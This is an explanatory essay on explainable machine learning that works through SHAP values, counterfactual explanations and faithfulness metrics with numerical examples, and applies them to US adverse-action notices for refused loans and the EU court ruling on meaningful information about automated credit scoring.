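# Why practical needs for model explanations are hard to turn into formal criteria

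## What explanations of a model are for, and how they are turned into mathematics

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets using past examples. For instance, a bank supplies records of earlier borrowers, including whether each one repaid, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers until the formula predicts repayment well. The result is a decision function f, which takes the data x of one person or case and returns a score f(x). The bank uses this score to decide whether to grant the loan.

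Some decision functions are short enough to read, such as a points table with six rows. For the many that are not, researchers have developed post-hoc explanations, which a program computes after the model is trained. Two common kinds explain a single prediction. A feature attribution gives each input feature, such as income or age, a number for its share in the prediction. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision, such as the same applicant with a somewhat higher income.

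### Why people ask for explanations

A borrower who is refused a loan may want an explanation to contest the refusal, a doctor may want one to decide whether to rely on a diagnosis, and a regulator may want one to find out whether a model discriminates. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed the reasons researchers gave for wanting interpretable models and found that the demand arises when the formal objective of training differs from what matters when the model is used. The usual measures of a model's quality only compare its predictions with the true answers, so anyone who also asks for an explanation must care about something outside that comparison. For example, an employer who automates hiring wants productive staff but also an ethical and lawful procedure, and typically nobody can optimise ethics or legality directly.

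Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. This was correct in the data, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withheld the treatment that kept those patients alive. Testing the model's accuracy on past records would not have revealed the problem.

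Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, made a more general claim that people need explanations when the problem statement is incomplete. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty, such as an engineer's uncertainty about a missile's position, because uncertainty can be quantified and a consideration missing from the problem statement cannot. They give five examples of incompleteness. Scientists want knowledge but have no full definition of it. Safety engineers cannot list every way in which a complex system might fail. An idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode. A training objective may stand in for a larger aim, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol and ignores whether patients will keep taking the drug. Two well-defined aims, such as privacy and accuracy, may also conflict in ways that people must resolve case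 by case. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanation where mistakes have minor consequences or long use has validated a system, and they name postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples.

People want explanations mostly where a need is hard to state formally. If someone could write the need down completely, an engineer could train the model to meet it, or test directly whether the model met it, and nobody would have to ask for an explanation. Yet whoever builds an explanation method has to give it a formal criterion, a mathematical condition or score that its output must satisfy, because a program cannot compute anything else.

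The argument is good, but it proves less than it seems to. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that researchers on fairness and privacy did formalise their criteria, and that rigorous work flourished there without interpretability. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) go further in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, arguing that if a measure of some property exists, an auditor should compute it rather than infer the answer from a general-purpose explanation. The philosopher Krishnan (2020) similarly argues in *Against Interpretability* that interpretability is often a means to an end, such as justification or non-discrimination, which people can pursue in other ways. Lipton also expects richer training objectives to close part of the gap for some problems.

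These replies reduce the difficulty but do not remove it. Fairness has several formal definitions, and somebody must choose among them. People also cannot measure a bias that nobody has thought of. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of word embeddings, which represent words as numbers. The makers of these embeddings never intended the gender bias that others later found in them. Even Bordt and colleagues accept that an explanation may help a developer see why a classifier is unfair once a measure has shown that it is.

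The argument also has a gap, because a criterion for an explanation does not have to capture the whole need. It only has to specify what a person must know about the model to judge the rest, much as a law can list the documents a house seller must hand over without defining a fair price. How well this works depends on the need. The question "What would have to change for a different prediction?" can be put into mathematics with little loss. Trust, which the literature often gives as a motive, is harder to formalise, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that any single statistic will ever do it. Lipton shows why, since trust can mean different things. If it means confidence that the model is accurate, measured accuracy is enough and an explanation adds nothing. If it means willingness to hand over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong, and above all whether a person would have got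 them right.

### The steps from a need to a conclusion

Between the person who needs something and the conclusion that person finally draws lie several translations. For an applicant whom a bank has refused, they might run as follows:

1. Need: the applicant wants to obtain a loan next year.
2. Question about the model: which change in the applicant's data would have led to approval?
3. Formal criterion: the nearest input, by some measure of distance, for which the decision is different.
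4. Method: a search program that looks for such an input.
5. Reader's conclusion: "If I earn 5,000 euros more, I will get the loan."

Parts of this chain appear in earlier work. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) summarises two earlier models, by Langer and colleagues and by Hoffman and colleagues, in which a method supplies information, the information gives a person some understanding, and that understanding helps them get what they wanted. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) sorts needs into goals, objectives and tasks, from understanding a model in general down to detecting mistaken or discriminatory behaviour. It also helps to separate the criterion from the method, because a method can fail by computing the wrong thing, however accurately, or by computing the right thing badly.

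Attempts to turn a need into a formal criterion often fail at the first step, because researchers guess the need instead of asking. Lipton (2017) took the title *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* from a stock phrase in machine-learning talks, and complained that few of the people who used it had asked doctors what they did want. He added that no method can meet some demands. If people want a lender's system to understand what a loan is, no explanation of a model trained on past cases will give it that understanding.

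One person may also have two needs that call for different questions. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, use age as their example. Learning that a younger person would have got the loan doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what to do next, but an applicant who wants to contest the decision as discriminatory may need that information. The formula for a counterfactual is the same in both cases, and whether to include age depends only on the need. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, draws a related distinction between the explanation of a car's warning light, which is that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and its meaning for the driver, which is that the car has to go to a mechanic. A repairer needs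 the explanation, while most drivers need the meaning.

The usual difficulty in turning a question about a model into a formal criterion is that too many criteria fit. Researchers can answer "Which features were important?" with dozens of attribution methods, and the answers differ widely. Bordt and colleagues conclude from this that the methods cannot all be formalising the same idea. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) attribute the difficulty to the order of work, and want researchers to define the problem formally before they design a method for it.

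A method may then fail to meet its own criterion. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that programs that search for the nearest counterfactual rely on rules of thumb, and may return a point that receives a different decision but is not the nearest one. Even a correct output can lead a reader to a false conclusion. Bordt and colleagues compare explanations with the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. Scientists have used p-values for generations and still mistake them for the probability that there is no effect. Readers of attributions make similar errors, such as taking a large number for a feature as evidence that the feature is a cause in the outside world.

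### SHAP and the nearest counterfactual, in numbers

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known feature attribution method. It borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the score. The calculation starts from a value function v(J, x): the average score when the features in a set J keep this person's values and all other features take values from a reference population. In the widely used interventional version, which Günther and colleagues adopt, those other values come from the population at large, regardless of the values that stay fixed:

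$$v(J,x)=\mathbb{E}\left[f\left(x^{(J)},X^{(\bar J)}\right)\right]$$

The SHAP value of feature j, with d features in all, is then

$$\Phi_j(x)=\sum_{J\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(J\cup\{j\},x)-v(J,x)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the average score when feature j takes this person's value. That change can depend on which features are already in J, so the fraction in front weights the changes so that the sum is their average over every order in which the features could enter.

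Suppose a bank scores loan applicants using the formula 2 × income + savings − 100, with both amounts in thousands of euros, and approves a loan if the score is zero or above. The average applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 20, so their score is 0. One applicant has an income of 30 and savings of 30. Their score is 60 + 30 − 100 = −10, so the bank refuses the loan.

The average score is 0 with no feature fixed, −20 with only this applicant's income fixed, +10 with only the savings fixed, and −10 with both fixed. Income lowers the score by 20 whether it is fixed first (from 0 to −20) or second (from +10 to −10), so its SHAP value is −20. Savings raise the score by 10 in either order, so their SHAP value is +10. The two values add up to −10, the difference between this applicant's score and the average. The order makes no difference here because the formula is additive, with a separate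 term for each feature. When features interact, the change depends on the order, and SHAP averages the changes over all orders.

The nearest-point counterfactual has a simpler definition. Write c(x) for the decision, approve or refuse, that follows from f(x). The counterfactual for a person x₀ is x₀ + δ*, where δ* is the smallest change that alters the decision:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x_0+\delta)\neq c(x_0)$$

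Günther and colleagues call such a point a strong counterfactual, and any other point with a different decision a weak one. For the refused applicant, the change has to add 10 points to the score. By straight-line distance, the smallest such change is 4,000 euros more income and 2,000 more savings. If the distance is instead the sum of the two changes, the smallest is 5,000 euros more income and no change in savings. The result also depends on the units. If an analyst records savings in tens of thousands of euros, a large change in savings becomes a small number, and the nearest approved point by the summed distance has 10,000 euros more savings and the same income.

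| Explanation of the same refusal | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, reference: the average applicant | −20 points | +10 points |
| SHAP, reference: no income and no savings | +60 points | +30 points |
| Counterfactual, straight-line distance | +4,000 euros | +2,000 euros |
| Counterfactual, sum of changes | +5,000 euros | no change |
| Counterfactual, sum of changes, savings in tens of thousands | no change | +10,000 euros |

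Every row is correct by its own definition. With a reference of zero, both features count in favour of an applicant whom the bank turned down. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) includes the zero-reference version among eight Shapley variants suited to commercial risk systems. The researchers stress that Shapley values are a family of definitions, one for each way of treating an absent feature. Shapley values are also hard to calculate exactly, because the calculation requires a value for each of the 2^d possible sets of d features. Thirty features have more than a billion such sets, so software usually estimates the result from a sample of them.

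A feature can have a SHAP value of zero and still affect the score. If the applicant in the example had savings of exactly 20, the average, the SHAP value of savings would be zero, but every further thousand euros would still raise the score by a point. Bordt and colleagues list the belief that such a feature is irrelevant among the common mistakes.

They also describe two ways to argue that a formal quantity captures an informal idea. One is convergence, where several independent attempts at a definition turn out to be equivalent, as happened in the 1930s with the idea of a computable function. The other is derivation, where people agree on the properties that any definition must have and then prove that only one definition has them. Feature attribution as a whole fails the test of convergence. SHAP has something like a derivation, since Shapley's formula satisfies attractive axioms, including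 that the values add up to the total and that a feature which never changes the payoff receives zero. But those axioms apply only once the value function has been chosen, and they leave open the choice of reference population, which is where the first two rows of the table differ.

### Faithfulness

The criterion that researchers invoke most often is faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what the model computes. It is easy to see why. A developer who removes the wrong feature because of an unfaithful explanation has wasted the effort, and the original fault is still there. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine what happens when researchers operationalise this requirement, that is, translate it from words into a formula that a computer can evaluate. They set out three existing translations:

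- Infidelity applies to attributions. It multiplies each feature's number by a small change in that feature, adds up the results and compares the total with the actual change in the score. The measure is the average squared error, and lower is better.
- Sufficiency applies to a selected set of features. It is the drop in the score when the model receives only those features, and lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when the model receives everything except those features, and higher is better.

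Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. In a made-up example, a model's score for "this product review is negative" starts at 0.5, rises by 0.3 if the review contains "awful" or "dreadful" or both, and rises by 0.1 if it contains "refund". A review with all three words scores 0.9. One explanation highlights "awful" and another highlights "refund". With only "awful" left in the text the score is 0.8, and with only "refund" it is 0.6, so the first explanation ranks higher on sufficiency. Deleting only "awful" leaves the score at 0.9 because "dreadful" is still there, while deleting only "refund" lowers it to 0.8, so the second explanation ranks higher on comprehensiveness.

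Infidelity gives an even odder result for the bank. When the applicant's income falls by one thousand, the score falls by 2, but the SHAP value of −20, used as a slope, predicts a rise of 20. The SHAP value is not an error. It is a comparison with a reference population, and infidelity treats it as a slope. Shanklin and colleagues attribute such disagreements partly to the criteria's different assumptions about what an explanation implies about the model, and they argue that choosing a criterion is not a neutral matter of measurement.

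Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) say in *Position* that faithfulness is typically necessary for an explanation to be useful, but rarely sufficient. They add that it may not be necessary for a user who only wants to know whether to rely on one output. Even a counterfactual that describes the model's behaviour perfectly can be useless to an applicant if it would require them to be younger.

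### Three ways to evaluate an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three kinds of evaluation by how closely each matches the practical need. The most direct, application-grounded evaluation, has real users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation, or pupils use a system that gives homework hints and then sit a test. The natural standard of comparison is how much an explanation written by a person would have helped. Such studies are slow and expensive, and they require experts' time.

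Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on simplified tasks, so that lay participants can take part. An experimenter may show participants two explanations and ask which is better, or give them an explanation and an input and ask them to predict the model's output. In a harder variant, participants must say how to change the input to get a different output.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property, such as the number of features in the explanation or one of the faithfulness scores, and shows that a method does well on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the property, and they list the choice of good proxies as an open problem. They also say the evaluation should match the claim, so a researcher who claims to help doctors should test the method with doctors. Freiesleben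 and König add that formal evaluation is enough by itself when the purpose is to estimate some quantity with the help of the model, because what matters then is how accurate and fast the estimate is.

Recent experiments give little reason to assume that explanations with good formal scores also work well for people. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared widely used automatic scores for counterfactuals with the ratings of online participants. The associations were weak and varied with the context, and combining more scores did not improve the prediction of the ratings. The participants were lay people judging quality, so the result does not show how well the counterfactuals would help someone make a decision. Ratings are also an imperfect guide to such usefulness. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and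 colleagues (2020) warn against relying on simplified tasks and users' own impressions.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, several of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, measured decisions as well as impressions. Their 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets. Each review showed the model's score, either alone or with one of the eight Shapley variants, in an otherwise identical display. Participants judged whether the case was a risk and reported their confidence. Formal scores for faithfulness and sparsity poorly predicted how clear people found an explanation or how useful it was for the decision. None of the variants made decisions more accurate than the score alone did. Participants were still more confident when shown explanations, which the researchers regard as a warning of automation bias, the habit of trusting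 a system's output without good grounds.

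## A refused loan in the United States: stating the principal reasons

US law already requires lenders to meet part of a refused applicant's need for an explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids discrimination in lending, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant a written statement of specific reasons or explain how to get one. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. US lawyers call each of these decisions an adverse action, and the letter informing the applicant is called an adverse action notice. The detailed rules under the Act are in Regulation B, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on them.

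Congress had several aims when it added the duty in 1976, which the CFPB describes in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Lenders who know they must explain a refusal have a reason not to discriminate. Applicants who know why a lender turned them down can improve their credit standing, or correct the record if the lender relied on wrong information. Congress also hoped the notices would help competition between lenders.

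These aims require different information. An applicant who wants to correct a mistake needs to know which facts the lender used, while one who wants to improve their standing needs to know what change would be enough to get the loan. The deterrent works on the lender, so it may succeed even if the applicant never reads the letter.

Regulation B requires the statement to be "specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender can't simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several rules:

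- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness is obscure to the applicant, such as the age of a car.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, and the lender need not add that the residence was too short.

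A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose a credit score they used and the key factors that lowered it. Under the commentary, that disclosure does not replace the reasons for the refusal itself.

The rules strictly require the stated reasons to be accurate, but require little else. For example, an applicant who reads "age of automobile" knows what the lender considered, but may not know whether an older or a newer car would have been better.

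In some cases the reason is obvious. If a lender automatically refuses everyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy. If an employee made the decision, the reasons must come from what that employee reviewed. But when a model combines many factors into a score, every factor on which the applicant did less than perfectly could count as a reason. Regulation B doesn't define "principal" in a way that a program could apply, so the lender needs a formal criterion for deciding which reasons are principal.

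### Picking reasons from a table of points

The commentary offers two such criteria for a scorecard, a table that gives the applicant points for each factor and adds them up. In both, the lender identifies the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The lender may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to either one's.

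Suppose a scorecard has three factors and a minimum passing score of 85, and an applicant receives 65 points.

| Factor | Applicant | Average near the cut-off | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 28 | −8 | 40 | −20 |
| Use of available credit | 15 | 27 | −12 | 30 | −15 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 33 | −3 | 38 | −8 |
| Total | 65 | 88 | −23 | 108 | −43 |

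The applicant's main weakness is the use of available credit when compared with people who only just qualified for a loan, but payment history when compared with the average applicant. In this example, people near the cut-off also tend to have poor payment histories, so the applicant's history stands out less among them. Both comparisons are reasonable, and the lender may choose either.

The comparison with people near the cut-off looks more useful to someone who wants to pass next time, because it picks out weaknesses that successful applicants did not share. But the top reason can still mislead, since neither ranking shows that the applicant is 20 points short. If they raised their points for use of credit to the near-cut-off average, they would have 77 points and the lender would refuse them again.

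The choice hardly matters in this small example, since a lender could name all three factors and the letter would be the same. With fifteen factors and room for four reasons, the choice can determine which factors the lender tells the applicant about.

Because the score is a plain sum, the gaps in the table are also SHAP values, with the people included in each average as the reference population. A lender that uses SHAP on a scorecard computes exactly what the commentary describes, and must make the choice of reference population that the commentary leaves open.

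### Two models with the same explanation

Many lenders want models in which the effect of one factor depends on another. High use of available credit, for example, may be a worse sign in someone who has recently missed payments. The statisticians at the bank Wells Fargo who wrote *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describe the search for reasons as straightforward for additive models, but "non-trivial even for linear models with interactions". They recommend baseline Shapley, a version of SHAP that compares the applicant with a single reference record instead of a whole population. With two features, the applicant's values can replace the reference's in only two orders. If x stands for the applicant's values and r for the reference, the value of the first feature is the average over both:

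$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,[f(x_1,r_2)-f(r_1,r_2)]+\tfrac12\,[f(x_1,x_2)-f(r_1,x_2)]$$

This example shows what the averaging can hide. Two lenders each use a model that checks whether an applicant has gone a year without missing a payment and whether their debts are below 40 per cent of their income. Model A approves a loan only if the applicant meets both conditions, while Model B approves it if they meet at least one. Each model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The applicant meets neither condition, and the reference applicant meets both.

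| Order in which the applicant's values enter | Model A: payments | Model A: debts | Model B: payments | Model B: debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, then debts | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Debts, then payments | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average (SHAP value) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Under model A, the first bad value is enough to lose the loan, and the second makes no difference. Under model B, the applicant still gets the loan after the first bad value, because the other condition holds, and loses it after the second. The averages are identical, so both lenders would send the same letter, naming missed payments and high debts as equally important. Yet the second lender requires the applicant to fix only one of these problems, while the first requires both and would refuse them again if they only paid off their debts.

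The calculation is correct, but the averaging removes the difference between the models that appears in the rows of the table. A lender could keep that difference by reporting only the change that each factor causes when it enters last, which is the change that fixing that factor alone would reverse. Under model A this change is 0 for each factor, so neither repair is enough on its own. Under model B it is −1 for each, so either repair is enough. However, these numbers sum to 0 under model A and −2 under model B, not to the total difference of −1. Shapley values do sum to −1, but here they don't show whether one repair is enough, which the applicant needs to know.

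The commentary gives a lender little help in choosing between these two calculations. The Shapley average and the last-step change both agree with the commentary's methods on an ordinary scorecard, so a lender could argue on that basis that either is acceptable. They differ only when factors interact. The commentary's methods don't apply in that case, because they compare points factor by factor and a model with interactions has no fixed number of points for each factor.

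How much this matters depends on what the applicant wants. An applicant checking for errors needs to know that missed payments and debts both counted, so the letter is useful whichever model the lender used. Under model A, though, correcting one wrong entry will not reverse the refusal if the other entry is right. For an applicant who wants to qualify next year, the letter is seriously incomplete because it does not state a change that would be sufficient. It still appears to meet Regulation B, which does not require lenders to state one. Counterfactual explanations are an attempt to provide this information.

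Interactions between factors also weaken the case for the rule that a lender need not say how a factor counted. On a typical scorecard, most people can guess that a longer credit history is better. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) presents a simulation in which that guess can be wrong. In the simulated data, a young credit file raises the risk of default for people who use less than about 18 per cent of their available credit and lowers it for people who use more. A notice that gave "length of credit history" as a reason would not tell applicants whether their history was too short or too long.

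They added this effect on purpose to test their method, so it is not evidence that real lenders' models behave this way. A lender can also prevent it by building a monotonic model, in which raising a factor never raises the score for some applicants and lowers it for others. Nair and colleagues discuss monotonicity as a desirable property of credit models. Monotonicity makes the bare name of a factor much more informative, but it would not help with the two lenders above, whose models are both monotonic.

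### When the main reason depends on the method

A lender also has to choose among explanation methods, which often give different answers for the same refusal. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement between two explanations and turned the answers into measures, such as how far two lists of top features overlap. They then compared six methods on four real datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. The data scientists they surveyed tended to resolve disagreements by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. Because a lender has room for about four reasons, even a modest disagreement can change which reasons appear in the refusal letter.

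Even when a lender uses only one method, the main reason for a refusal can change with the comparison group. Sudjianto and Burakov show this using baseline Shapley on a model made of many small decision trees. They compare each refused applicant in the simulation with 50 approved applicants from a narrow band just on the passing side of the cut-off. They pick the 50 from the band either at random or by choosing the people whose records are most similar to the applicant's, as measured by the trees.

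One simulated applicant has a recent serious delinquency, meaning a badly overdue debt, and uses 53 per cent of their available credit. When the applicant is compared with a broad sample from the band, the delinquency contributes most to the gap in scores. People in the more similar group have payment records closer to the applicant's but use only 27 per cent of their credit on average. When the same model is used to compare the same applicant with this group, credit use contributes most.

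One case does not show how often this happens, but it is hard to call either answer a mistake. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the Shapley rule does not determine which comparison group to use. Neither does the commentary, because both groups consist of people who narrowly passed. The random sample is closer to the commentary's wording, which refers to the average of such applicants. The similar group arguably gives the applicant better information, because its members passed despite a comparable history.

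The lender also has to choose how to put the numbers into words. Sudjianto and Burakov treat the credit limit, the balance and the share of the limit in use as a single block, because changing one without the others would produce an impossible record. If this block contributes most, the lender has to decide whether to write that the balance was too high, the limit too low or the share in use too large. Separate SHAP values for the three fields would not generally add up to the value for the block.

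A credit analyst may reasonably use "reason" in another sense, to mean a factor that adds information about the risk of default once the rest of the record is known. Sudjianto and Burakov measure how much it adds by the change in the odds of default. Suppose applicants who are alike in every other respect default 10 per cent of the time, and those who also have this applicant's use of credit default 20 per cent of the time. The odds rise from 10:90 to 20:80, which multiplies them by 2.25. The natural logarithm of 2.25, about 0.81, is the evidence that the use of credit adds.

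This quantity can differ sharply from a factor's share in the score. If two fields record the same missed payment, each adds nothing once the other is known, so both receive zero, although the missed payment matters. Averaging over the order in which the fields become known would give each half of the evidence. Sudjianto and Burakov do not offer their measure as an adverse action reason, because a notice has to explain the score that the model gave. Their distinction is useful to lenders because a factor can account for much of the score gap while adding little information to the rest of the file.

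### Testing the tools

FinRegLab, a US non-profit that researches technology in finance, worked with Stanford researchers to test explanation tools that lenders might use. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), they ran open-source methods and products from seven companies on credit models of differing complexity. Some tools gave reliable information about what drove a refusal, but quality varied and no single tool was best for every purpose. These results are fairly encouraging for lenders who choose and test a tool carefully, but buying a well-known one may not be enough.

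The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) covered examinations of institutions that use credit scoring models. According to the law firm Hudson Cook, the examiners reported that some car lenders had not tested whether their methods for selecting reasons produced accurate results.

It is less clear what would count as validation. In a note to Circular 2022-03, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible for some models. The warning applies to methods that replace the model with a simpler one or estimate SHAP values from a sample. It applies less to baseline Shapley, which can be calculated exactly. With six blocks of factors, the calculation takes only 64 runs of the model for each reference applicant, or about 3,200 for 50 of them. A lender can prove that the resulting numbers add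 up to the difference in scores, but as Sudjianto and Burakov note, this does not establish that the lender chose the right people for the comparison.

### The CFPB's present position

Two CFPB circulars dealt with these notices. In Circular 2022-03, the agency concluded that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) concerned the sample forms in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons.

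Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list shows that the agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of other guidance documents. In the notice of withdrawal, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB's acting director gave three grounds: the agency wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies; it was cutting back its enforcement and so had less use for guidance; and it did not think anyone's reliance on the documents was a reason to keep them. The notice describes much of the earlier guidance as inconsistent with the statutes, but its examples concern bank fees and advances on wages, not credit notices. It also describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

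The legal duty has not changed, because the statutes, regulations and official interpretations all remain as they were, as the National Consumer Law Center stresses in an article for lawyers who represent consumers (NCLC (2025)). The commentary's two comparisons therefore still apply, as does the requirement that reasons accurately describe the factors a lender scored. NCLC adds that courts can still find the reasoning in a withdrawn document persuasive. Much of the reasoning in Circular 2022-03 is simple: if a lender must give accurate reasons whatever technology it uses, it breaches that duty by using a model that makes this impossible. A rule under Regulation B's sample forms also still applies, so a lender whose real reason is missing from the checklist cannot just tick the closest one.

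The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, including the removal of the "effects test" for discrimination, but none concerns the reasons in a notice. Enforcement, however, has weakened. In the withdrawal notice, the CFPB said it would limit its own enforcement to what statutes require, and noted that the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Justice and the states have overlapping powers.

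## A refused phone contract in Vienna: what counts as meaningful information

US law requires lenders to send refused applicants a statement of the principal reasons. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much less specific. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. Where it permits them, the person can usually give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", without defining "meaningful". Researchers disagreed for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In a case about a phone contract costing 10 euros a month, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, ruled on 27 February 2025 that it did.

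### A good score and a refusal

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to disclose anything more. It had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that this didn't enable her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

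CK had won, but she still received no explanation. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, refused because it considered that the agency had already said enough, although the agency had added nothing since the ruling. CK challenged that refusal too. Vienna's administrative court then noticed that the agency's information appeared to be untrue. The score and other details sent to CK showed very good credit standing, but the phone contract had been refused on an assessment that she could not pay 10 euros a month.

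A false account of this kind could mislead someone. Suppose an agency scores each person from 0 to 100 on age, address and employment, and passes anyone whose average is at least 50. If the three factors have equal weight, a customer with scores of 80, 20 and 80 averages 60 and passes. But if the program counts address three times, her average is (80 + 3 × 20 + 80) / 5 = 44, and she fails. If the agency then tells her that the factors had equal weight, she has no reason to suspect that she was refused because of her address.

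### The expert's list and the Court's answer

The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose, then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required that disclosure. The CJEU's answer differed considerably from the expert's.

| The expert's list | The CJEU's answer |
|---|---|
| The personal data used, such as date of birth, address and sex | Required: CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used |
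| The mathematical formula | Not enough by itself if it is complex, and the agency need not disclose the full algorithm |
| The value CK received for each factor | No specific ruling |
| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | No specific ruling |
| Scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the account | No general duty; if a controller says that information contains other people's data, an authority or court decides what CK may see |

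The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. A company has this duty even if its system is complicated. The agency also had to explain how the actual assessment produced a result so different from the one it sent to CK.

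The judges said that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but the judges left the decision to the national court and did not specify which data should vary, by how much, or whether one example is enough. In the invented case, an agency could comply by saying that an address value of 30 instead of 20 would have raised the average to 50. It could also report how the score responds to each factor in turn, which would tell the customer far more.

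Under the judgment, the person must be able to understand which data the system used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but the addition fits the judgment's demand for an explanation of the procedure. It makes a large difference to a formal criterion, because a list of features is enough to show which data were used, but explaining how they were used requires a description of the decision function.

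### Turning the judgment into criteria

The judges compared the word "meaningful" across translations of the GDPR. They found that the Dutch and Portuguese versions stress usefulness, the Romanian relevance, and the Spanish and Polish importance, while the English and German words can also mean that information is easy to understand. They decided that these meanings complement each other. Together with the rest of the judgment, this means that the information must be relevant, intelligible, true of the actual decision and usable to contest it.

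Formalising relevance means choosing between a criterion that lets in irrelevant features and one that can leave out the real reasons. The looser criterion includes a feature if changing it can change the score for some applicant. If a model uses addresses only for people under 25, a 40-year-old's explanation would still list her address, which made no difference to her score. The stricter criterion includes a feature only if changing it alone would alter this person's result. The lender in the previous section required both a clean payment record and low debts. An applicant who met neither condition would get an explanation that listed no features, because changing either one alone would still leave her refused.

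Truth is the requirement closest to a mathematical test. If the agency describes its procedure completely enough for someone to carry it out, the described procedure is a function g that can be compared with the actual decision function f. The description fails if g(x) differs from f(x) for CK's data x. The "equal weighting" account apparently failed, since it came with a good score and the actual assessment was bad. Passing the test for one person proves little, though. A customer with values of 60 for all three factors has an average of 60 whether or not the program counts address three times. To tell the two rules apart, she would need the scores of people whose values differ between factors, so the expert had good reason to ask for comparison scores.

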